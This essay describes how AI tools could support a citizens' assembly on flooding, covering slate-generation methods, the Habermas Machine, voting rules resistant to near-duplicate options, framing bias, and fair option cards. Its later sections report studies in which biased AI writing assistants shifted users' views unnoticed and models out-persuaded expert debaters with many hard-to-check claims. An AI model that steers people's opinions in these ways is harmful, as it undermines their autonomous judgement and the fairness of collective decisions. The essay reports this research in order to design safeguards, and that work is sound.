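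In a 2025 follow-up, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Fish and colleagues set a word budget for the slate and let the number of statements vary. If nine people in ten share an opinion, a slate with one statement for them and an equally long one for the dissenter would mislead readers about how common each view is. Under a word budget, the majority gets nine-tenths of the text. With 100 words for 40 residents, four people can claim ten words, which is enough for "Enlarge the storm drains and install a pump." Fish and colleagues also prove that the guarantee weakens only gradually when the model's answers are somewhat wrong.

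### How well the predictions hold up

To test the queries, Fish and colleagues asked 100 people in the United States to write about abortion and to rate five sample statements on a scale from 0 to 6. GPT-4o then predicted each rating from the rest of that person's answers. It was off by 0.93 points on average. When two ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It made most of its mistakes when the true ratings were one step apart, which is a problem because choosing between several decent drafts depends on these small differences.

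The generative query was harder because GPT-4o could write a statement for people who were likely to agree but was poor at identifying them. The researchers used software to group participants with similar views, asked the model to write a statement for each group, and kept the draft with the best predicted ratings. Errors in the predicted ratings can therefore affect both which draft is chosen and whom it represents.

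The full process produced five statements about abortion. Three were clearly pro-choice and one was pro-life. The fifth expressed unease about abortion but supported making it legal in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people rated the statements, and the researchers matched 20 people to each statement so that the average rating across the matches was as high as possible. Of the 100 people, 84 said their matched statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

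GPT-4o scored 78 when it read all the answers and wrote five statements in one go, so the more elaborate process gained six people but used much more computing. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) counts the many model calls behind each generative query as a practical drawback. The process looks somewhat better on neglected groups. For each slate, Fish and colleagues looked for the largest group of people who would all have been better served by the same statement from the other slate. That group had five people for their slate and nine for the one written in one go, and it would have taken 20 to break the guarantee.

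*The Deliberative Deficit* argues that models are weak at predicting people's preferences over new statements, especially on contested topics, where the method would be most useful. Predictions about abortion, a highly contested topic, were decent, but those participants had spent a median of 26 minutes writing, and the model also had each person's ratings of four other statements. A resident who sends the assembly one page about her flooded kitchen gives the model much less information.

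For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest a check they call "trust, but verify". Participants vote on the finished slate alongside statements they wrote themselves. The group adopts the slate only if no participant's statement would have served enough members better. For a slate of five representing the 40 members, any eight who would be better served by the same participant's statement could send the slate back. The check takes perhaps half an hour and bases the final decision on real ratings instead of predicted ones.

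### How the Habermas Machine looks for one statement

A slate can contain statements that contradict each other. The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built and named after the philosopher, looks for a single statement that a whole group will endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on British participants, usually in groups of five, with questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question took about 15 minutes:

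1. Each participant privately writes a short opinion.
2. A model writes many candidate group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicts how each person in the group would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to decide which candidates the group will see.
5. Participants rank the statements they are shown and write critiques of the winner.
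6. The system writes new candidates that take account of the critiques, holds another predicted vote, and lets participants rank the results.

The model takes over evaluation in the third step, before anyone has seen a candidate statement. If the group sees four statements out of 32, the system has rejected the other 28 based on predicted votes. Participants can turn down the statements they are shown, but they can't choose one they never saw, and the only draft that mentions the drains might be among the 28.

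Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2025) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that people endorsed. Showing people a few randomly chosen drafts instead would be easy, but would lose that benefit. A compromise for the flood assembly would be to pin all 32 drafts to the wall, mark the ones the system selected, and let any two members put a rejected draft back into the vote.

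### What the experiments found

More than 5,700 people took part in the experiments, but the best-known result comes from 439 of them, in 75 groups. One member of each group acted as mediator and wrote a statement, as did the machine. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the mediator's 44 per cent. The mediators were ordinary participants who had some training and were promised a bonus if their statement won, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional mediator. The machine's statements were also about 20 words longer, but participants still agreed with them more after Tessler and colleagues adjusted for length.

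The critiques helped. In three sets of groups, between 64 and 68 per cent of participants preferred the revised statement to the first one. To check whether people preferred the later version just because they had worked on it, the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but only some of the new statements used them. Participants gave higher rankings to the statements that used their critiques.

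People's opinions also moved closer together. In the first set of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Agreement also increased in the rounds where a human mediator's statement won, but not when people only read one another's opinions, so having a mediator may matter more than whether the mediator is an AI.

To see whether the machine drowned out minorities, the researchers used text embeddings to place each opinion and statement on a line between the two sides. Minorities made up 29 per cent of a group on average. Their views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. This is reassuring about the balance between two sides of a yes-or-no question, but it is weak evidence about how the machine treats an unusual suggestion like a pump, which may not lie on that line.

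The researchers also held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the British population, and the results were similar. But the assembly lasted three hours in total and included no expert evidence, so participants didn't have to reconcile a group statement with what an expert had told them.

The groups were small too. For larger ones, Tessler and colleagues suggest working in layers, where each table agrees on a statement and the machine then searches for agreement among the tables. Members could inspect the result at every layer, but people who share a view might be scattered across tables. If eight of the 40 members want to pay farmers upstream and one sits at each of eight tables, each is outnumbered four to one. Their view could disappear from all eight statements, although a fifth of the assembly holds it. If the predictions were right, a slate drawn from the whole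 assembly would guarantee those eight a statement.

### Whether agreement is the right goal

Several critics object to the machine's purpose more than to its performance. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe argues that an AI consensus generator raises problems about the nature of the agreement it produces and about moral inclusivity. Volpe and others worry, as Zaghouani sums it up, that optimising for agreement can turn deliberation into a product, even though its legitimacy depends on the process.

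In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández explains that participants do four tasks, all in private: they write an opinion, evaluate statements, write a critique and evaluate again. They never have to defend a position to someone who disagrees, because the machine predicts their preferences instead of having them argue. Palomo Hernández adds that the process cannot end with a finding that people's views are irreconcilable. Habermas himself expected people to enter a discussion open to agreement, not necessarily to reach it.

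In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra calls the result a "consensus machine". He points out that the experiments measured endorsement and agreement but not whether participants came to trust, respect or understand one another. He also worries that people who see the machine as neutral will question its statements less. This concern is reasonable, since participants rated the machine's statements as less biased than the human mediators'.

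The designers, Tessler and colleagues, partly answer this. They write that common ground can include a clear account of a dispute, such as "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which gives people an agenda for their next discussion. They regard everything the machine writes as a proposal for participants to criticise, change or reject. They also accept that people may lose trust and empathy when they never meet, and say it is unclear how much this matters for reaching a good proposal.

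Their answer shows that such a system could report disagreement, but the version they tested was trained to write statements that people would endorse. An experiment could settle whether people endorse an honest account of a dispute as readily as a pleasant compromise. Tessler and colleagues expect that, in large groups, optimising for endorsement might produce short, bland statements. The flood assembly could easily get "We want safe homes and a strong community", which all 40 members would sign and which rules out none of the 13 options.

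A simple safeguard is to require every draft to contain what Zaghouani calls a "tension" line, which names a conflict the group has not resolved. For the flood assembly, a draft might read: "We agree that tenants must not lose out. We disagree about whether protecting this district justifies sending more water downstream." This statement may be less popular, but it gives members a question to discuss after lunch. The machine's private procedure would then add to their discussions rather than replace them, which makes the complaint about isolation much weaker.

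An assembly can also write its own statement and use AI for parts of the job. *Supporting Citizens' Assemblies with AI Tools*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes a winter 2025 pilot at a Finnish citizens' assembly on energy consumption. The pilot tried AI tools for writing questions to experts and for summarising, prioritising and editing the arguments in the participants' joint statement. The researchers used surveys and observation to study how to divide the work between participants, facilitators and AI. Prioritising needs the most care, because ranking arguments by importance is a large part of weighing them. The members of the flood assembly could let a model tidy the sentences but decide themselves which argument comes first.

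### How an extra option can change the winner

When people choose among more than two options, the result can depend on how many versions of each idea are on the list, and a model can easily generate many versions. The council's ballot did not have this problem because it had only two options, so the one that more people preferred would win.

Suppose that 24 members now prefer relocation and 16 prefer the wall, so relocation would win a vote between the two. Then a model splits relocation into three near-duplicates that differ only in which removal firm the council would hire. If each member votes for one option and the supporters of relocation divide evenly, each version gets eight votes and the wall wins with 16, an example of the spoiler effect.

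Letting members rank the options does not necessarily help. The Borda count gives an option one point for each option that a voter ranks below it. With only relocation and the wall on the list, relocation again wins by 24 points to 16. Now add a glass-topped wall, which every member ranks just below the plain one:

| Ranking | Relocation | Wall | Glass-topped wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 members: relocation, wall, glass-topped wall | 48 | 24 | 0 |
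| 16 members: wall, glass-topped wall, relocation | 0 | 32 | 16 |
| Total points | 48 | 56 | 16 |

The wall wins by 56 to 48, although nobody has changed their mind about whether it is better than relocation. A near-duplicate hurts the original option when people vote for only one, but here it helped. Anyone who can add options could exploit this, and a model could cause it by accident if it suggests a lot of barriers.

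Voting theorists have studied the problem since 1987, when Nicolaus Tideman proposed a test for it. Two options are clones if every voter ranks them next to each other, and a voting rule passes if removing one clone never changes the result (except that the remaining clone may win in its place). Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, lists three well-known rules that pass:

- Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, passes those votes to each voter's next choice, and repeats until one option is left.
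- Ranked Pairs compares the options two at a time and accepts the results in order, starting with the largest margin and skipping any that would contradict the ones already accepted.
- Schulze's method also starts from these comparisons, but it looks at chains of victories and judges each chain by its narrowest win.

All three choose relocation in both examples. Under instant runoff, votes for an eliminated version of relocation pass to another version, until the last one has 24 votes against the wall. Under the other two methods, the glass-topped wall makes no difference, because relocation still beats each wall by 24 to 16. The Habermas Machine uses a rule with this property because its 32 drafts are bound to include some with nearly the same meaning.

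The rules differ on options that many people like second best. In the first example of the council's short ballot, the floodable park beat both the wall and relocation in direct comparisons but had only ten first choices. Instant runoff would eliminate the park and elect the wall. Ranked Pairs and Schulze's method would elect the park, because both choose the option that beats every other one directly whenever there is one. This makes them better suited to an assembly looking for an option most people can accept. They are harder to explain, but organisers can publish a grid of all the direct comparisons. If one option wins all its comparisons, members can check the result without knowing the rest of the rule.

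Even these three rules don't guarantee that a near-duplicate won't change the winner. Real voters rarely all rank two options side by side, and Delemazure proves that, with four or more options, all three rules can fail if any share of voters, however small, ranks something between the two. The rules do better in practice. In data from Scottish local elections, figure-skating judges and small deliberating juries, removing one of two similar candidates changed the winner less often the closer they were to being clones, particularly under the rules that pass Tideman's test. A good voting rule therefore reduces the problem, but it is still worth removing near-duplicates before the vote.

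### Merging duplicates and choosing the shortlist

A model can flag options with similar wording, but that is a poor guide to whether people see a difference between them. A better test is Delemazure's measure of near-clones, which is the share of voters who do not rank the two options next to each other. Perfect clones score zero. In any set of rankings of 13 options, the average over all pairs is 11/13, or about 0.85, so a pair close to zero stands out.

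The flood assembly holds a trial ranking of its 13 options. Only three of the 40 members separate "pay upstream farmers" from "upstream fields with flood doors", which gives a score of 0.08. Twenty-six members separate "relocate the nearest households" from "buy houses as owners choose to sell", which gives a score of 0.65. Most software would rate these two options as similar, but only relocation forces anyone to move. Only the first pair is a candidate for merging.

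The members who proposed the options should have the final say on merging them. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) describes a project in which a roughly representative group of Americans wrote and rated principles for an AI system to follow. Anthropic, which ran the project, removed duplicates and slightly altered the principles before training a research model on them. Such edits may be sensible, but the person who wrote a principle can best judge whether the new wording keeps her meaning. In the flood assembly, the member who proposed paying farmers agrees to merge, as long as the payments can go ahead even if nobody fits flood doors. The member who proposed rented homes on higher ground then offers to fold her option into relocation if the homes come first, a merger that no similarity score would have suggested. The members who support relocation accept.

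That leaves 11 options for a shortlist of five. If members ticked their favourites and the five options with the most ticks went through, a majority of 21 who ticked the same five could fill the whole shortlist. The single transferable vote prevents this, and Delemazure lists it among the rules for choosing several winners that pass the clone test. Members rank the options, and any option with seven first choices gets a place, so any seven members can make sure that the assembly studies an option by ranking it first. (Seven is the smallest number that no more than five options can reach with 40 votes.) Surplus votes pass to the next choice, and so do votes for the weakest options as they drop out.

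This method can still drop an option that everyone ranks second. The organisers therefore use the same ballots to check whether any option left off the shortlist beats every other option in direct comparisons. If one does, they add it as a sixth.

The model does not vote or predict votes. Eight members rank the storm drains and pump first, so that idea gets a place on the shortlist on its own support. It came from four letters and was nearly lost under "local infrastructure". The wall, relocation with rented homes first, the raised houses with a park, and the upstream fields with flood doors take the other four places.

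## Describing the options without steering the choice

The flood assembly has a shortlist of five options, and most members will know each one mainly from a short written description. A model that drafts these descriptions can get every fact right and still slant the choice, for example by writing that relocation "abandons 200 homes".

### Two kinds of framing

The best-known example of a framing effect comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people and choose between two programmes. One group of 152 students read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose the certain option. Another 155 students read about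 the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first programme, 400 people would die for certain, while under the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this group chose the certain option.

Tversky and Kahneman explain this by saying that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further gain or loss matters less than the one before. The word "saved" makes people start from everyone dying. Saving 200 people then feels more than a third as good as saving 600, so the certain option looks better. The word "die" makes them start from everyone living. Losing 400 people then feels more than two-thirds as bad as losing 600, so the gamble looks better.

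There is a similar choice of wording for the flood wall. Suppose the river has a 1 per cent chance of coming over it in any year. If the risk stays the same and each year is independent, the chance of this happening at least once in 30 years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 per cent. "A 74 per cent chance of staying dry for 30 years" and "a 26 per cent chance that the river comes over the wall at least once in 30 years" describe the same risk.

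Framing can also work by emphasising different facts. Of two accurate descriptions of relocation, one might begin with the danger of drowning and the other with the primary school losing its pupils.

Organisers should treat differences in wording and differences in emphasis separately. When two wordings state the same fact, a change in people's choices can only come from the wording, and printing both is an obvious remedy. Emphasis has no neutral baseline, because any description short enough to read leaves out most of what is true, and somebody has to choose what to include. A list of three benefits and three drawbacks is balanced only if all six matter equally, which is for the members to decide.

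A member who turns against relocation after reading about the school may have learned a good reason to oppose it. The political scientist Druckman (2001) reviewed research on framing and found isolated cases of incompetence, but concluded that citizens mostly use frames in a competent, well-reasoned way. The assembly should prevent any one author, human or machine, from choosing everything that is emphasized, but it doesn't need to protect members from emphasis itself.

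### How often models change the framing of a text

A model that drafts descriptions usually works from somebody else's text, such as an engineer's report or a resident's letter. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models change the tone of the text they summarise. On average, the tone changed in 26.4 per cent of cases. In 10.1 per cent, the summary gave noticeably more weight to the beginning of the source.

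An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, used GPT-4o-mini to label 1,000 news interviews, 1,000 reviews of electronic goods and a summary of each as positive, negative or neutral. Most changes between original and summary were to or from neutral, and complete reversals were rare. In the reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. If this also happens with flood options, the summary of a resident's enthusiastic letter about a park could sound lukewarm, while the summary of a dry council report would keep its tone.

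This measure counts every change of tone as a fault, which is too strict. In one example, a buyer praises a tablet's apps and appearance, complains about its storage and battery, and says he is returning it. The classifier labelled the review neutral and the summary negative. The summary omitted some of the praise, but "negative" seems a fair label for a review by someone who is returning the product.

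According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews or summaries written by a model. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 52 per cent for those who read the originals. The researchers deliberately chose summaries with extreme changes, so an ordinary summary would probably have a much smaller effect.

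None of the 18 remedies tested worked in every case. When Llama 3 8B summarised reviews, telling it to be an unbiased summariser and keep the original sentiment left the rate of tone changes about the same (15.2 per cent, up from 14.5), while the share of summaries that favoured the beginning of the review rose from 7.0 to 22.9 per cent. Most of the models in this study were small, and newer ones may do better, but organisers shouldn't assume that a model will be neutral because they asked it to be.

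### Why a model should not be the only judge of neutrality

Several studies from 2026 found that wording also changes what models choose or recommend, so a second model may not be a reliable check for slant in the descriptions.

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for advice on 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal rights. Each request gave either the chance of success or the matching chance of failure. The two wordings produced different recommendations (yes, no or uncertain) in 32.4 per cent of cases. Reversals between yes and no made up only 0.6 per cent, so a check for reversals alone would have missed almost all the changes. In a smaller test with three models, repeating the same wording produced different answers only 7.1 per cent of the time, which rules out chance as the main explanation.

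Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, rewrote dilemmas so that the wording appealed to different values, stressed the short or long term, or made the consequences more vivid. On average, the models' decisions flipped 28.6 per cent of the time. Value-laden wording had the largest effect. In three small models, it flipped 36 to 47 per cent of decisions, while plain paraphrases flipped 18 to 22 per cent. Vivid wording had no more effect than paraphrasing. Some of the value-laden versions arguably changed the facts, since "a post with harmful ideology" and "a contested idea" make different claims. Even so, a model that reacts strongly to such wording may miss the slant in describing an option as one that "protects a historic community".

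The most dramatic result is also the hardest to interpret. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave 82 models a dilemma in which A is always safe and B is safe only if enough others choose it. The models chose B in 4.3 per cent of trials with the first wording and 68.8 per cent with the second. But only the first wording states that anyone who chooses A will survive, so some of the difference may come from models failing to infer this from the second. The result is still a useful warning for descriptions of flood options, because members can also fail to infer what is left unstated.

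*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) provides contrary evidence. It compared 20 models with 360 people on choices between simple gambles. Models trained to reason through problems were almost unaffected by the order of the options or by whether they were worded as gains or losses. Conversational models were highly sensitive to both, more so than people.

Choosing a reasoning model might therefore seem to solve the problem, but gambles have an expected payoff that a model can calculate, and a choice between a wall and a park doesn't. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the stable reasoning models in that study, yet its advice changed in 32.6 per cent of Zhang and colleagues' main cases. (In their smaller test, which used conversational wording, the figure was 14.1 per cent.)

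A model could recognise a loaded word and still be swayed by it, just as people can know that a picture is an optical illusion and still see it wrongly. So it makes sense to have a model list suspicious phrases. However, if the wording of a description affects how a model views an option, it may also affect whether the model judges the description to be fair. People who disagree about the options should decide whether the description is fair.

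### Whether discussion cures framing

The members will discuss the options for days, but this may not remove a slant in how the options were described unless they hear conflicting perspectives. *Framing and Deliberation* (Druckman and Nelson, 2003) reports an experiment in which conversations that included conflicting perspectives eliminated the effect of a frame people had already met, while conversations that included only common perspectives did not reduce it.

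This is encouraging for an assembly whose members come from different backgrounds. The political theorists Aubin Calvert and Mark Warren have also argued that mini-publics, such as citizens' assemblies, might overcome framing effects. But if all 40 members have read the same slanted description, they may disagree about a great deal without anyone challenging the slant. For example, they could argue over whether the wall is worth the money while all assuming that it would keep the district dry.

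Even when people hear both sides, a strong frame can beat a weak one. If the wall has a memorable slogan and the storm drains have a paragraph about pipe diameters, equal time won't make them equally persuasive. The organisers should therefore include the conflicting perspectives in the descriptions rather than rely on someone to raise them.

### Order, decoys, polish and long lists

The order of the options can steer people even when each description is fair. People tend to give a little extra attention to whatever comes first, and candidates at the top of a ballot often gain a small advantage. Varying the order takes little effort. With five options and 40 members, the organisers can put each option first in eight members' packs and shuffle the rest. They should also shuffle the descriptions whenever a model compares them.

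A decoy is an option that makes a similar option look better. Suppose the wall is cheaper than the floodable park but may send more water downstream, and members find it hard to choose between them. Someone then adds an earth bank that costs more than the wall, protects fewer homes and sends just as much water downstream. The bank is clearly worse than the wall, but still cheaper than the park. Few people will choose it, but experiments on consumer choice since the early 1980s have found that adding such an option can draw people towards the one that is clearly better than it. Members can easily see that the wall is better than the bank, which may make the wall seem the sensible choice overall.

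Voting rules that handle near-duplicates well don't solve this problem, because the decoy changes what members prefer before they vote. The hydrologist and engineers should look for any option that is no better than another in any respect and worse in at least one. The organisers can then remove it or mention it as a variant in the other option's description.

A more likely problem in practice is that some options are better presented than others. The council has wanted a wall for years and has a 60-page study and an artist's impression of people strolling beside it, while the proposal for storm drains comes from four letters. Members could easily mistake this difference in preparation for a difference in quality. Every option should have the same headings and length limit, and either all or none should have pictures. Missing facts should be marked "not yet known", with the name of the person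 who is finding out. The engineers also need to spend comparable time on each option, or they will have figures for the wall but not for the drains.

Organisers may also worry that too many options will overwhelm people, which psychologists call choice overload. The evidence for a general effect is weak. In 2010, Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues pooled 50 experiments and found an average effect close to zero, although results varied widely. A 2015 meta-analysis by Alexander Chernev and colleagues found that overload was more likely when the options were complex, the task was difficult or people were unsure what they wanted. All three conditions apply to flooding, but an assembly has several weekends, expert witnesses and facilitators. Five options seem manageable, mainly because members can question the experts about each one, so there is no good reason to go back to two.

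### A standard option card

A standard card makes omissions easier to see. Each option gets one card with six headings:

| Heading | What to write | Rule for every card |
|---|---|---|
| What is done | Who does what, where and by when | Use verbs that supporters and opponents both accept |
| Cost | The total cost and who pays | Cover the same number of years |
| Who gains | How many households, and how | Count people in the same units as the losses |
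| Who loses | How many households, and how | Include people outside the district |
| What is uncertain | Known chances and unanswered questions | Give both halves of every probability |
| Strongest objection | One or two sentences from supporters of a rival option | Name the option they support |

The rule about probabilities has the best evidence, at least for models. When Zhang and colleagues stated both the chance of success and the chance of failure, the rate at which models changed their advice fell from 34.2 to 6.7 per cent. Telling the models to look past the wording reduced it only to 22.8 per cent. The study didn't test whether people benefit as much, but giving both figures takes only one extra line. It also supplies what the original disease problem leaves out, since "200 people will be saved" doesn't state what happens to the other 400.

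Adding information to a card doesn't necessarily make it neutral. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave models a choice between a safe option and a gamble. Without more information, the models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the options were worded as losses rather than gains. In other runs, the same models could first open cards on topics such as cost, reliability and the worst case. When they could open up to four cards, the gap shrank from 62 points to 4 for GPT-4.1 but grew from 60 to 66 for GPT-4o-mini.

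Their cards were also one-sided. Most of the added details counted against the gamble, so part of the improvement may have come from pushing the models towards the safe option. The flood assembly's card has a similar weakness. Four of its six headings are likely to bring out drawbacks, and a new idea will usually have more unknowns than a familiar one, so every option could look worse than doing nothing. The organisers should therefore write a card for doing nothing, with the same headings, including who loses and the strongest objection.

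### Drafting the cards

A model can help without controlling the final wording:

1. The hydrologist and engineers write down the facts for each option, with their sources.
2. The model drafts each card twice from those facts, once as a supporter would write it and once as an opponent would.
3. A facilitator compares the two drafts. Facts that appear in only one show what each side would rather leave out, and words that appear in only one are often doing the persuading.
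4. The facilitator writes a single card that keeps the facts either side considers important and replaces the loaded words.
5. A member who supports the option and two who support rival options review the card. If they cannot agree on a word, the card gives both versions and says who prefers each.
6. The facilitator cuts every card to the same maximum length, and the organisers vary the order in members' packs.

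Nobody appears to have tested this procedure as a whole. Conflicting perspectives worked in Druckman and Nelson's conversations, but this procedure introduces them before the cards reach the members, which may not have the same effect. The reviewers also know more about the options than most members by then, so they may overlook a phrase that misleads a first-time reader. Two residents from outside the assembly could read the cards and explain each option back to the facilitator. Organisers can check separately whether the wording affected the final vote.

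### Rewriting the card for the wall

Suppose the organisers had skipped these steps and asked a model for a short, appealing card about the wall. The middle column shows how the reviewers might correct that card.

| Slanted card | Corrected card | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| **What is done:** Protects a historic community with a proven modern wall. | The council builds a two-metre wall along 1.2 kilometres of riverbank. Work takes three years. | "Protects" and "proven" assume that the wall will work. The community is just as historic under the other four options. |
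| **Cost:** Just £19 a year for each household in the city. | £22.5 million over 30 years: £18 million to build and £150,000 a year to maintain. The city pays. | With 40,000 households, the two figures agree, but dividing by households and years makes almost any scheme sound cheap. |
| **Who gains:** 200 families keep the homes they love. | 200 households can stay where they are, with less risk from the river. | The draft guessed how people feel about their homes and left out that some risk remains. |
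| **Who loses:** Some residents may notice a change in their view. | About 60 households downstream could have deeper floods. Some homes beside the wall lose their view of the river. | The draft mentioned the smallest loss and omitted the largest. |
| **What is uncertain:** Built to withstand a 1-in-100-year flood. | Each year there is a 1 per cent chance that the river comes over the wall and a 99 per cent chance that it does not. Over 30 years, the chances are 26 and 74 per cent. The wall does not stop water coming up through the drains. | "1-in-100-year" can sound as if the next such flood is a century away. The drains are a separate cause of flooding that the draft ignored. |
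| **Strongest objection:** Some people find walls ugly. | Supporters of the upstream fields say: "It keeps us dry by sending water to people who have no say here." | The draft chose an objection that is easy to dismiss. Loaded language is acceptable here because the card says whose it is. |

The wall's supporters then object that "deeper floods" could mean anything from a damp doorstep to a ruined ground floor. The hydrologist expects the water to be five to ten centimetres deeper, so the facilitator adds that figure. The supporters also point out that the card for the upstream fields gives the number of homes that option would protect but leaves out the farms it would flood, and the facilitator sends the card back for correction.

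## Helping participants weigh reasons without supplying the conclusions

The flood assembly now has five options, each with a card that supporters and opponents have corrected. Members still have to decide how much it matters that a wall could deepen floods downstream, and what they would tell a family who lost out. A model can help by asking questions or raising objections. It can also change people's minds without their noticing, and the evidence for this is strong enough to rule out some uses.

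### Why a warning does not protect people

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in Science Advances in March 2026, reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote short essays on issues such as the death penalty. Some received autocomplete suggestions that the researchers had biased towards one side. For example, a participant might type "In my view" and see the model finish the sentence with a constitutional argument against executions, as Science News describes in *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the side the suggestions favoured, on a five-point scale, than people who did not, even if they accepted none of the suggestions. About three-quarters of the people who had AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

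The suggestions influenced people more while they were writing than when they read them as static text. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people writing with AI shift from searching their own memories for ideas to evaluating and elaborating on what the AI presents, which is a likely reason for the difference. A member who sees "relocation would tear apart a close-knit community" starts considering whether she agrees, and may never write about the damp bedroom she had meant to mention.

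The researchers warned people, either before or after they wrote, that the assistant was biased, but "nothing helped", Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had already found the basic effect among 1,506 people writing about social media, in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*.

In these studies, the researchers deliberately biased the assistant, which no honest organiser would do. But a model's answers may favour walls or relocation without anyone intending it. If members found such a model balanced, their judgement would be no more reliable than that of the study participants who said the same of the biased assistant.

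Models can also persuade people openly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In one, 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the policy issues and had about eight paid hours to research them. Text conversations with the debaters moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat. AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a model raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

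The models' advantage seems to come from the number of claims they make. They averaged about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters given extra coaching. People were also very poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether people felt their partner had made things up (0.05).

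Among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the models' persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An assembly that votes within weeks may vote before the effect fades.

A disclaimer such as "This tool may be biased" is therefore an inadequate safeguard, because it leaves members to detect the bias themselves, which the participants in these studies could not do. A word limit would help more, but the restricted model still persuaded people as well as a coached elite debater. Organisers need to control the model's objective as well as how much it writes.

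### A chatbot that asks questions

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested a model that tries to help people think without persuading them. Their experiment, from October 2026, involved 1,173 people in the United States. Each person read a short factual briefing on one of three policies: work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by police, or ending federal funding for public broadcasters. They then spent seven minutes in one of three ways:

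- talking with an AI "reflector" about their view (128 groups)
- writing about their view alone, guided by similar questions (132 groups)
- watching an unrelated video (131 groups)

Afterwards, they discussed the policy by text for ten minutes in groups of three, with no AI present.

The reflector is instructed to help the person state her view and the main consideration behind it, separate what she knows from what she assumes, and understand how someone might disagree. Its replies must be two or three sentences long. It may introduce one competing consideration, but not a string of objections, which could make people defensive. If the person asks for a fact, it suggests a search she could do herself.

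The instructions also forbid it to:

- argue for or against the policy
- praise, validate or criticise the person's position
- try to make her less extreme
- invent counterarguments just to challenge her
- use emotional pressure or tell her what to believe

The researchers measured the discussions with the Discourse Quality Index (DQI), a coding scheme that scores how well speakers justify their claims and respect one another. Marco Steenbergen and colleagues developed it in 2003 for parliamentary debates, drawing on Habermas's ideas about good discussion. Li and colleagues adapted it for online chat:

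| What the index scores | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Ignores what others said | Responds to it or builds on it |
| Level of justification | Gives no reason | Gives at least two complete reasons |
| Content of justification | Appeals to a group's own interest | Appeals to the common good, including the needs of the worst off |
| Respect for groups | Only negative about those affected | Says something positive about them |
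| Respect for demands | Only negative about others' proposals | Says something positive about them |
| Respect for counterarguments | Ignores them | Acknowledges and values them |
| Constructive politics | Sticks to a position | Proposes a compromise on the issue at hand |

In the flood assembly, the message "I'm for the wall" would score poorly. A much better message would be, "The farmers are right that a flood costs them a crop, but we could pay them for each flood, and the school would stay dry." It gives a reason, takes the other side seriously and suggests a compromise.

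Groups that had used the reflector scored higher than groups that had watched the video (d = 0.31) and groups that had written alone (d = 0.27). These differences, measured in standard deviations, are small to moderate. About 62 per cent of the reflector groups scored above the middle video group. The reflector groups averaged 0.23 points more per message than the video groups, or about one extra point for every four messages. Writing alone produced no detectable improvement over the video.

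### Problems with the scoring

Google's Gemma acted as both reflector and judge, so it may have given higher scores to messages that resemble its own writing. The reflector also encouraged people to give reasons and consider the other side, both of which raise the index score. That would be a fair way to improve a discussion if people thought harder as a result, but some may only have learned to write "I understand that..." before repeating their position.

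To check Gemma's scores, Li and colleagues had Gemini, another Google model, score every message. The two models' group scores correlated at 0.88, which is reassuring, although models from the same company may share preferences. They also had three people rate each of 108 messages. The human and Gemma totals correlated at 0.70, which is decent, but there was almost no correlation on respect for groups (0.05), where most messages get the same score. On respect for counterarguments, the human and Gemma scores matched exactly for only 43 per cent of messages. A stronger test would have people score whole discussions without knowing which groups used the reflector.

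It is also unclear what improved, because none of the seven parts of the index differed significantly between the reflector and video groups when tested separately. In the comparison with writing alone, only the level of justification differed significantly.

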